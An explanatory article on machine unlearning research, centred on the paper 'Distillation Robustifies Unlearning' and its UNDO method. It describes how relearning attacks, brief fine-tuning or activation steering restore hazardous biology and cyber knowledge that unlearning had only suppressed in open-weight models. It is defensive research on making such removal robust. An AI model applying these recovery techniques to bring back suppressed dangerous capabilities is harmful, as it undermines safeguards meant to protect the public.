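# Harish Kamath and "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning": hiding or removing what a language model has learned

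## How unlearning methods work and why further training undoes them

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. The first use was privacy, because someone with a right to have their data deleted may also want it removed from any model that learned from it. Safety became another use with large language models, which learn from more internet text than anyone can check, some of which relates to biological weapons or breaking into computers. Cleaning the text and training again from scratch is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to remove unwanted knowledge and capabilities from a finished model.

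Unlearning methods make a model fail tests of the unwanted knowledge, but they may have either removed that knowledge or only suppressed it. Removal means the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer support the capability, so regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Suppression means the weights still support the capability, but the model's answers no longer show it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

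Lee, Foote and colleagues took up this question in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (June 2025), which they presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their main finding was that a fresh network trained to copy an unlearned model's outputs picks up the wanted abilities and leaves much of the hidden capability behind. Nine people wrote the paper through MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Harish Kamath, the fifth author and one of the core contributors, built the first working version of the experiments on hazardous knowledge. All nine worked on the early ideas, and the paper's claims are joint rather than Kamath's personal opinions. He later worked at Anthropic on attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another.

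### Three ways to unlearn

A developer starts with two sets of examples. The forget set shows the capability to remove, and the retain set shows the capabilities to keep. When the target is a capability, neither set has to be part of the original training data. For example, a sample of texts on dangerous pathogens can stand in for all the training data on that subject. The developer then trains the model a little more, using a loss (the quantity that training reduces) with one term for each set. Lee and colleagues used three such losses.

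Gradient difference, or GradDiff, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. A language model trains by predicting the next word or word fragment, and its cross-entropy loss is high when it gave little probability to the one that actually came next. GradDiff minimizes

loss = −(cross-entropy on the forget set) + (cross-entropy on the retain set)

The minus sign on the forget term makes training increase the model's error on unwanted text. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the forget term can keep falling indefinitely and damage the model's other abilities. The retain term has to preserve those abilities.

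Maximizing entropy, or MaxEnt, aims at ignorance instead of error:

loss = (distance from a uniform guess on the forget set) + (cross-entropy on the retain set)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On unwanted text, the ideal MaxEnt model gives every possible next word the same probability. The method works well, judging by the model's answers. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a small model trained on arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to forget, fell from about 87% to about 1%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%.

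Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the outputs alone and works on the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next:

loss = (squared distance of forget-set activations from a random direction) + (squared distance of retain-set activations from those of the original model)

When an RMU model processes hazardous text, its middle layers produce something close to noise, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. The paper that introduced RMU also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer attacks.

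All three losses measure the model only as it is now, and none includes a term for what it could do after a little more training.

### What further training brings back

That missing test is a relearning attack, in which the tester trains the unlearned model further, usually on examples from the forget set, and measures how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several learning rates and judge a model by its worst result. They call unlearning robust if, even in that worst case, the model still performs well on the retained capabilities and poorly on the forgotten one.

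If an unlearned model regains a capability after further training, that alone is weak evidence that the capability was still there, because a network can learn almost anything from enough data. A fair test compares the model with an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. If the unlearned model regains the capability much faster than the oracle acquires it, unlearning had left some of it in place. This comparison can't be made for a large commercial model, because nobody has an oracle for one.

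Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They made a model unlearn lists of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The facts used for retraining don't reveal the held-back ones, so correct answers about the held-back facts must come from information still in the weights. Under their strict definition, information is removed if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. This means the weights would look no different if the true answer had been the other one.

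The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and plain training on wrong answers, each tuned to reduce accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio overstates the share of knowledge that survived, because guessing alone gives about 25% accuracy on four-option questions, but it is still far higher than it would be if the knowledge had been removed.

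Facts that a model had learned in a later, separate round of training were harder to recover after some unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught the model these facts and then applied unlearning methods. The recovery rate stayed under 35%, close to guessing, after GradDiff or wrong-answer training, but remained high after RMU. Several popular benchmarks use newly taught facts like these, so unlearning probably looks better on them than it would on knowledge from the original training. The test could also miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others.

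Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested unlearning on hazardous biology. RMU lowered the open-weight model Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Brief further training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, raised it back to 61.6%. For comparison, they gave a copy of the model ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Its accuracy fell to 27.9% and rose back to 57.0% after the same further training. RMU therefore protected no better than refusal training against someone who can retrain the model.

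| Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% |
| After RMU | 29.9% |
| After RMU, then ten retain-set examples | 61.6% |
| After refusal training | 27.9% |
| After refusal training, then ten retain-set examples | 57.0% |

Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score without retraining it. They altered its activations while it ran, left its weights unchanged, and got 64.7%, as good as the original model. Altering activations this way could have taught the model very little, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

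*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines benign relearning as recovery after training on data that share no example with the forgotten target. Such cases are hard to judge in language models, since a model may work out a lost fact from others it kept. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues therefore used small image classifiers, for which training the oracle was feasible. They unlearned a set of atypical airplane pictures and then trained on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the oracle stayed at 50%.

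Relearning can restore whole categories as well as individual pictures. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one unlearning method cut accuracy on forgotten image classes to between 0% and 28%, and a relearning attack restored it to between 92% and 100%. An experiment in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) helps explain why this is so easy. Adjusting only the final layer of an image classifier, using only the retained classes, cut accuracy on a forgotten class to exactly 0%, with about 93% on the rest, so a network can score perfectly on forgetting even when every layer but the last is unchanged.

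Some researchers blame the way people apply the methods. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in 50 unlearning runs, forgetting survived a later attack if it happened before general performance began to suffer, but was usually reversible if it happened afterwards. As little as 0.1% damage on the retain set could ruin robustness. This would explain why Deeb and Roger, who tolerated 5%, found almost none. The objection is fair and may point to better methods, but their finding still holds for the usual practice. Deeb and Roger also recovered the facts after much stronger unlearning, so both sides agree that increasing its strength does not help.

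*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that GradDiff and related methods were generally less vulnerable to relearning than RMU.

### Measuring depth inside the network

Relearning tests are slow, and each covers only the attacks someone thought to try. In 2026 several groups tried to measure directly how deep unlearning goes.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, do it by transplanting activations between models. They need a full model that learned everything, a retain-only model that never saw the forget set (an oracle, in other words), and the unlearned model under test. The procedure for one fact runs as follows:

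1. All three models process the same question and answer.
2. At one layer, the researchers overwrite the full model's activations with those of the retain-only model and record how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. Call this drop Δ1. A large Δ1 means that the layer carries the knowledge.
3. They repeat the transplant with activations from the unlearned model and get a second drop, Δ2.
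4. They divide Δ2 by Δ1. A ratio near 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as empty of the fact as the oracle's. Near 0, the full model can still read the fact out of them.

The Unlearning Depth Score averages this ratio, limited to between 0 and 1, over the layers that carry the knowledge, with more weight on layers where Δ1 is large. Lee, Kim and Jo scored 150 unlearned versions of a small Llama model, made with eight methods. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forgotten material from models that had not. With each method at the setting that did best on conventional measures, GradDiff scored 0.515 and RMU 0.667. These results all come from one benchmark, TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors. A model has to be specially taught these facts, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies, and the scores may make the methods look more effective than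 they are.

Decoding a model's middle layers directly is quicker than the transplant, but it can overstate how much unlearning has erased. For one forgotten fact, a direct decoding method measured the erasure as 80% complete, while the transplant measured it as 21%. Unlearning had changed the activations into a form that the method could not decode but the full model could still use. Łucki and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024. Direct decoding of their RMU model gave 31.8% accuracy on the biology questions, barely above guessing, but training on ten harmless examples then restored the knowledge.

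*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an internal score can predict relearning. The score, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. It translates the output of the model's middle layers into words, correcting for how later layers would change it. It then counts how often the author's name ranks among the top ten candidates even though the model never outputs it. A score of zero corresponds to the retain-only model and one to the original. Of 398 publicly released unlearned models, all trained on TOFU, 85% scored higher than the retain-only model, and the median score was 0.69.

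Song and colleagues then attacked a sample of these models. Those with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts (+0.35). Unlike a relearning test, an internal measure can therefore give a rough warning about a model as a whole before anyone has attacked it. But among models that had passed the usual output tests, where a forecast would be most useful, the correlation with recovered facts was only +0.18, and the score did not predict which particular facts would return.

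The same experiments also provide the best evidence that unlearning does not always merely suppress knowledge. GradDiff models with a high depth score regained only 2.5% of the held-out facts, and RMU models with a high score regained none. Low-scoring versions of the two methods regained 80% and 69.5%, respectively, so the settings evidently matter as much as the method. The high-scoring GradDiff models also stayed about as useful as the others in the comparison. There is no usefulness figure for RMU, which matters because a badly damaged model also resists relearning, and the depth score, which is capped at 1, does not distinguish such damage from clean removal.

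Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for such damage by comparing a model's performance on the forget set with its performance on harmless text from the same field. After RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about ten-thousandfold on the hazardous text and about a hundredfold on the harmless text. It did not change on general text, so testing only general text would have missed the damage.

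No single internal measure has yet worked for every kind of attack. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose measuring how tightly a model's activations cluster on questions about the same subject, which doesn't require a comparison model trained only on the retained data. This measure tracked recovery after unlearning, but the direction of the relationship depended on the type of attack. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found that none of the families of methods they surveyed met the strictest standard, equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set.

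Song and colleagues tried to train hidden knowledge away by adding an internal score, J-Access, to the loss. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that attacks recovered rose from 28% to 39%. Training had made the knowledge harder for the probe to detect but left it in the weights.

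## Why copying outputs into a fresh network leaves the hidden capability behind

An unlearning method that trains a model's outputs would ideally make the model answer exactly as an oracle would. Lee and colleagues trained a model to match an oracle almost exactly, but it still relearned the unwanted capability quickly. A randomly initialized network given the same training learned the capability slowly, and their method relies on this difference.

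### Matching an oracle

The experiment had two settings. In the language setting, the models had about 100 million weights, and the aim was to keep English and remove Korean. In the arithmetic setting, they had about 300 million, and the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. The arithmetic data mixed bare equations with word problems about marbles and cookies. The procedure was the same in both settings:

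1. Train a reference model on everything. For language, this meant a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean.
2. Train an oracle of the same size without the unwanted data. In arithmetic, extra English text replaced the multiplication and division.
3. Train a copy of the reference model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both wanted and unwanted text.
4. Train a randomly initialized network to reproduce the same outputs on the same text.
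5. Retrain the oracle and both copies on the forget set for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates.

Steps 3 and 4 are distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token i a probability P_T(i), and the student gives it P_S(i). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student:

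loss = Σᵢ P_T(i) · log( P_T(i) / P_S(i) )

If the teacher gives one token 90% and another 10%, a student that gives each 50% has a loss of about 0.37.

In both settings, both students' losses fell nearly to zero, so their outputs were almost the same as the oracle's. During retraining, the student that had started as the reference model regained the unwanted capability quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the oracle's speed. This held at every learning rate. The retraining attack was strong, using about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language setting. In arithmetic, even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, so the evidence is the difference in how fast the models learned.

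The random student is the control. Both students saw Korean text during distillation and learned to imitate the oracle, and they differed only in their starting weights. Neither the Korean text nor the imitation can therefore explain the fast relearning.

Some calculus shows how models with equal outputs can learn at different speeds. One small training step changes a model's outputs by approximately

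−η · J Jᵀ · g

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. Two models with the same outputs have the same g when they train on the same text, but their J can differ because it depends on the weights. In the student that began as the reference model, small changes to the weights could still bring Korean back, and a test of the outputs alone can't detect this.

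GradDiff and MaxEnt both train outputs, so a better loss of the same kind would probably not make them robust. The result is weaker evidence about RMU, which trains activations. In a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's first author, Bruce Lee, suspects that no low-compute method can remove a capability robustly, because the weights that support it also support many other behaviors. The well-tuned GradDiff models that regained only 2.5% of held-out facts are some evidence against this, although newly taught facts like those are probably easier to remove than a language.

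*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible counterexample. The researchers started with Zephyr-7B and trained it to match a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. They then trained this student on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions barely moved, from 31.32% to 31.97%, while an RMU version of Zephyr rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. But they did not retrain the student on biology, which would have been a much stronger attack. In a separate test of resistance to harmful requests, their distillation lost its advantage over ordinary safety training once harmful examples made up 20% of the retraining data. The biology student may therefore resist accidental recovery and still hold the knowledge.

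### Replacing the oracle with an unlearned model

A developer who already had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with a trained model whose unwanted capability had been suppressed by an ordinary unlearning method. Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, then distills the suppressed model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. The student trains on the original training text, including the unwanted parts, for as many steps as the original model did.

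In the arithmetic setting, the MaxEnt teacher got almost no multiplication or division right. After "7 × 8 =", an ideal MaxEnt teacher gives every token the same probability, and the loss is lowest when the student does the same. That target contains no information about the right answer, 56. After "12 + 7 =", the teacher usually still favors the right answer, and the student learns to favor it too. The student also inherits the damage from unlearning, which had lowered the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction by 8 points.

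In both settings and with all three unlearning methods, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied. In some cases it was nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the student relearned faster than the students of the other two methods.

RMU had also produced the worst teacher in that setting. It kept only about 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right. Lee and colleagues suggest that the teacher's quality limits the student's robustness. Three methods are too few to establish this, but it is plausible, because a student can learn whatever the teacher still shows. Getting a good teacher also takes careful tuning. At one learning rate, GradDiff left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83%, but at the next higher rate, accuracy fell to 1.5%.

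Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, provide some support from a different setup. Their teacher is the original model with an added instruction to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher and learns to answer that way without the instruction. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct ones:

| Teacher | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | General questions (higher is better) |
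|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 84.3 |
| Model told to forget Harry Potter | 4.3 | 78.3 |
| Model told to refuse every question | 15.7 | 50.5 |
| Model after gradient ascent | 17.4 | 42.9 |

Gradient ascent is the forget half of GradDiff, without the term that protects other abilities. The student of the gradient-ascent teacher forgot less and lost much more general knowledge. These results show that a student can copy a teacher's faults, but Zhong and colleagues did not test robustness with a relearning attack. Their student also keeps the original weights, so the oracle-matching result suggests that it would relearn quickly.

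### The explanation from subliminal learning

Lee explains the success of the fresh network with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard demonstration, a model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. According to Lee, this happens only when teacher and student start from the same weights. If a suppressed capability behaves like such a trait, a fresh network should not pick it up.

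The theory behind this uses the same matrix J. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + d, where d is small. Their outputs then differ by about J d. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJ d. The overlap between that movement and d is

dᵀ JᵀJ d = |J d|²

which is never negative. To this approximation, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever text it trains on. When the two start from unrelated weights, d is large, the approximation fails and the guarantee disappears. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, the original argument covers only a single step from shared starting weights.

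Lee's account fits the original study of subliminal learning, whose first author, Alex Cloud, also co-led the unlearning project. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. Later work shows that "only" is too strong. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says that the effect works "primarily" with shared starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker across models than within one.

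Tang and colleagues tested the condition with small Pythia language models. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote, and compared the students with controls whose teachers had no such preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
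| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is far stronger within the same model. In a second model family, OLMo, transfer was no stronger between models that shared only their starting weights than between models that shared only their training text. Models can evidently share an origin to different degrees, and that origin includes more than their initial random weights.

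Number sequences also carry less information than the training signal in Unlearn-and-Distill, where the student is trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. When Tang and colleagues used such probabilities, the preference passed between different models about as readily as within one. Much of the transfer came from the extra probability the teacher visibly gave to words related to the animal. In a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names cut the transfer sharply within one model and left almost none from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Transfer between unrelated networks in this setting therefore seems to depend mainly on information present in the outputs.

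This supports a weaker version of Lee's explanation, in which a fresh network picks up little from its teacher beyond what the teacher's outputs contain. The comparison is still loose, because Tang and colleagues did not test suppressed capabilities. A favorite animal is a trait that the teacher shows when asked, while an unlearned model has stopped showing its capability. They found that Pythia models very early in training acquired almost nothing from teachers at later stages, but a student in Unlearn-and-Distill trains long enough to pass that early stage. Subliminal learning also doesn't explain the oracle-matching result, because the teacher there had no hidden capability to pass on and the fast learner already had the capability in its own weights.

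### Leaks, and the comparison with data filtering

If unwanted knowledge reaches the student mainly through the teacher's outputs, the method depends on how much of it those outputs still contain. A teacher can leak this knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centers in two towns, one public and one secret, and the developer deletes every sentence that names the secret town but keeps one that names the public town. When predicting the town's name in that sentence, a teacher that has learned both locations will give some probability to each, and a student trained on those probabilities learns about both. A model trained on the sentence itself would learn only about the public town.

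*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that distillation can pass on information about memorized examples that the student never saw. The amount can be small, as Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They counted 1,955 passages that a large teacher had memorized word for word but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not. A student trained on the same text to match the teacher's probabilities picked up only 18 of them. A student trained on text the teacher wrote picked up 2.7 times as many. These counts cover only exact recitation, and a student that can't recite a passage may still have learned something that would speed up relearning.

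Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the study that retrained models on some facts and tested them on others, raised an objection that centers on leakage. In an online discussion of the paper, he argued that distilling an unlearned model amounts to data filtering. On this view, an RMU model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves like the original, so distilling it uses it as a classifier that selects which text the student learns from. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on a few labeled examples, apply it to the whole training set, and skip or scramble the targets wherever it detects harmful text. The main gain from Unlearn-and-Distill would then be saving some computation by using one model as both classifier and teacher.

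The authors replied that unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data in the language setting, while filtering requires a decision about every document. This does not answer Roger, whose classifier would learn from an equally small sample and label the rest automatically. The authors also argued that a developer can test an unlearned model and correct it before distilling it, whereas the effects of filtering appear only after training. Roger doubted that this helps much, because good behavior on a test doesn't show whether the model produces noise on the relevant training text.

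The reply about leakage is stronger. Addie Foote, the paper's second author, pointed out that filtering the text doesn't stop a teacher from leaking unwanted knowledge through its predictions on the remaining text. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, the team removed the unwanted material from the distillation data but left the teacher unchanged, and the student still did well on the unwanted task. Filtering did work for English and Korean, where wanted and unwanted text have little in common. Unlearning changes the teacher's predictions, so it could in principle stop such leaks. Roger expected that an RMU model would leak about as much as the original on any text it failed to recognize as harmful, but he was only about 60% sure. Foote thought that small differences in the probabilities on harmless text mattered. The team had not run the experiment that would settle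 this.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" includes a failed case which shows that filtering the training data can work better than unlearning followed by distillation. Working with children's stories again, the researchers made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student. The student relearned quickly, which they say would not have happened if they had filtered those stories out of the training data. Trees share most of their context with the rest of a children's story, so a teacher's outputs can reveal what it learned about them in many places. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology in much the same way, so it is probably harder to remove than Korean was.

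## Adding noise to save compute, and the test on hazardous knowledge

With Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer in effect trains the model twice. To save compute, Lee and colleagues looked for a student that could start with part of the original weights instead of none. They named the method Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO.

### Damaging the model instead of starting afresh

UNDO has three steps:

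1. Unlearn: an ordinary method such as MaxEnt suppresses the unwanted capability.
2. Noise: the developer copies the suppressed model and damages the weights of the copy.
3. Distill: the damaged copy trains to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model until it works again.

The second step follows a formula:

new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random noise

Here α, a number from 0 to 1, sets the fraction of the old weight that is removed, and β sets the size of the noise. The noise comes from a distribution commonly used to initialize networks. For example, suppose a weight is 0.50, the noise value is 0.20, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.012, so the new weight is 0.212.

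At α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. If α and β are both 1, the copy is an ordinary randomly initialized network, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

The example also suggests why α matters more than β. Shrinking took the weight from 0.50 to 0.20, while the noise moved it by only 0.012. When Lee and colleagues varied both numbers in the language setting, a higher α consistently slowed relearning and often required more distillation. β made little difference except at α = 0.1, where full-sized noise could help. At other settings, smaller noise usually worked as well or better. The method works even with β = 0, which only shrinks the weights, so damage across the whole network seems to matter more than randomness. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee adds that enough damage is necessary for robust unlearning but does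 not guarantee it.

### How much robustness the compute buys

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues scored robustness as the share of the gap between unlearning alone and data filtering that UNDO closes:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearning) / (P_filtering − P_unlearning)

P is a model's performance on the unwanted capability after a relearning attack, and "filtering" refers to the oracle. In an invented example, the model that only went through unlearning gets 80% of multiplication problems right after the attack, the oracle 50% and the UNDO model 65%. UNDO has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the other two, so its score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the attacker does no better against the UNDO model than against the oracle.

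"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" measures compute as the number of distillation steps divided by the number of steps needed to train the oracle. Distillation stopped once the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained capability, or after one pass through the original training data. This measure leaves out the extra compute needed to run the teacher alongside the student at each distillation step, and the work of labeling all the training data for perfect filtering.

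With β fixed at 0.1, damaging the model more made it more robust, but the damage took longer to repair. In the language setting this trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before robustness improved meaningfully. At α = 0.6, recovery took about 35% of the original training data in the language setting and about 20% in arithmetic.

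Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of data filtering while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This saves 20–40% of the compute for a developer who already has an unfiltered model and would otherwise retrain from scratch. A developer who has not yet trained a model saves no compute, because they would have to train the original model before applying UNDO. The evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards.

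Lee and colleagues then compared UNDO with other methods designed for robustness. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect its outputs, which should make further training less effective. Representation noising (RepNoise) adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. UNDIAL also uses distillation, but without damaging the network first.

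Before any attack, plain GradDiff and MaxEnt struck a good balance between what the model kept and what it forgot, but that balance worsened quickly once relearning began. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated significantly under stronger attacks. UNDO, at α = 0.6, held up better than the other four methods at every attack strength in both settings.

UNDO also used far more compute than the other methods. For arithmetic, MaxEnt needed only 10 training steps. But extra training can't fully explain UNDO's resistance to relearning, because the undamaged student in the oracle-matching experiment was also distilled for the full length and still relearned quickly.

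### The test on hazardous knowledge

For a more realistic test than Korean or multiplication, the team used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters, and the biology and cyber questions from WMDP. They measured the damage to the model's other knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Even the ordinary unlearning step was difficult, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. WMDP comes with texts to forget and texts to keep, but the two collections differ in many ways unrelated to hazard. Lee and colleagues suspected that a method could achieve a low loss by learning those differences, with little effect on the model's answers to the test questions. So they had Gemini Flash, another Google model, write questions and answers from both collections, so that hazard would be the main difference between the two sets.

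They then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. These settings shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise, despite the method's name. They trained the student on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. Because they did not have Google's training text, they used educational web pages, Wikipedia and conversations written by other language models.

UNDO made hazardous knowledge in both biology and cyber harder to relearn, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 points on average. On biology, no other method beat it on both general knowledge and resistance to relearning, though several came close to the same balance. On cyber, it was competitive but not clearly better. The test was demanding for every method because the team tried many attacks and reported the most successful. Each existing method resisted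 some attacks and failed against others.

The drop in MMLU scores makes the improvement harder to interpret, since general damage can itself slow relearning. Other methods that lost a similar amount of general knowledge resisted relearning about as well, so the test doesn't show that UNDO removed more than they did. There was also no oracle version of Gemma to compare with, so the team could not calculate the robustness score, and it is unclear how close the students came to removal.

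More damage might have given a clearer result, but the model did not recover from it:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

An accuracy of 0.25 is no better than guessing. The setting that had worked well on the small models left Gemma with no measurable general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues think the student trained too little. The small models had needed 20–35% of their original training data to recover at α = 0.6, more than a thousand times the share Gemma received. Lee and colleagues expect an AI company, with more compute and the original training text, to avoid this problem. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the substitute text may also have been too narrow to restore everything Gemma knew.

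A WMDP run took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. At that pace, distilling on 20% of Gemma's original training data would take the chip more than a year, which is a small job for a large AI company but a big one for a research team. A partial test looks feasible, since distilling on ten times as much text as the WMDP run used would have taken about three days, enough to see whether MMLU began to recover at α = 0.35.

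### Kamath's experiments

Harish Kamath's early version of the WMDP experiments informed the team's later approach, according to the paper's contribution statement. Addie Foote ran the WMDP experiments in the paper. Kamath also worked on when to add the noise in UNDO and what the student should copy.

The published version of UNDO adds all the noise once, at the start, but a developer could instead alternate smaller amounts of noise with rounds of distillation. Kamath implemented and tested such schedules while the team was first developing UNDO. When a reader of the team's online summary proposed alternating, a co-author replied that they had tried different schedules and that, for the same total noise and the same gain in robustness, distillation was faster when the noise was added once. The co-author cautioned that these experiments were not comprehensive.

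With help from co-author Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Kamath also explored a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's activations instead of its outputs. Activations give the student more to learn from at each token, so this could reduce the compute that distillation needs. It could also weaken the protection. Lee, Kim and Jo showed with activation transplants that an unlearned model's activations can still contain hidden facts, and a student that copies those activations might learn the facts too. The paper gives no results for this variant, which the authors have since named as a direction for future work.

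### The dispute over cost

Fabien Roger, who had compared Unlearn-and-Distill to data filtering, found UNDO's results underwhelming. He had hoped for nearly perfect robustness at 1% of the compute of the original training, but closing half the gap to data filtering took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, which he considered far too much. He also doubted that anyone would want to use an intermediate amount of compute. He argued that if a developer is ready to use half the compute of full training, distilling into a fresh network takes little more, is less risky and gives better protection.

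The authors replied that no such trade-off had existed before, and that the score understated the method's robustness because their attack was unusually strong. Roger agreed about the score. The attack's strength is only a partial answer, though, because the score already counts the oracle's result as full robustness. UNDO may close more of the gap against a weaker attacker. Roger expected that even a run using 1% of the compute of full training would make a model harder to jailbreak (trick into misbehaving with a clever prompt), but the team had no experiments with that little compute.

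They also warned against treating the 30% as fixed, since AI companies may have faster ways to distill. Another reader had expected a full distillation to take about a tenth of the compute used in the original training, and was surprised that it took about as much. A co-author was surprised too, and offered two possible reasons. The team had not adjusted the temperature, a setting that evens out the teacher's probabilities so that unlikely words count for more, and this might have slowed the student's learning. They might also have trained the original models too briefly, which would make distillation look slow by comparison. Nobody has tested either idea. If full distillation of large models needs only a tenth of the compute, UNDO would need less too, but there would be less reason to use it, because starting from a fresh network would already take little compute.

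The authors also argued that companies already distill large models into smaller ones to save on running costs, so the added expense would be lower. That argument works better for Unlearn-and-Distill than for UNDO. A fresh student can in principle be any size, although the team only tested students as large as their teachers. An UNDO student is a damaged copy of its teacher, so it is the same size. One author suggested starting from a damaged version of an existing smaller model instead. But if that model had learned from the same unfiltered text, its weights would contain the unwanted capability too, and the developer would have to damage the model enough to remove that capability.

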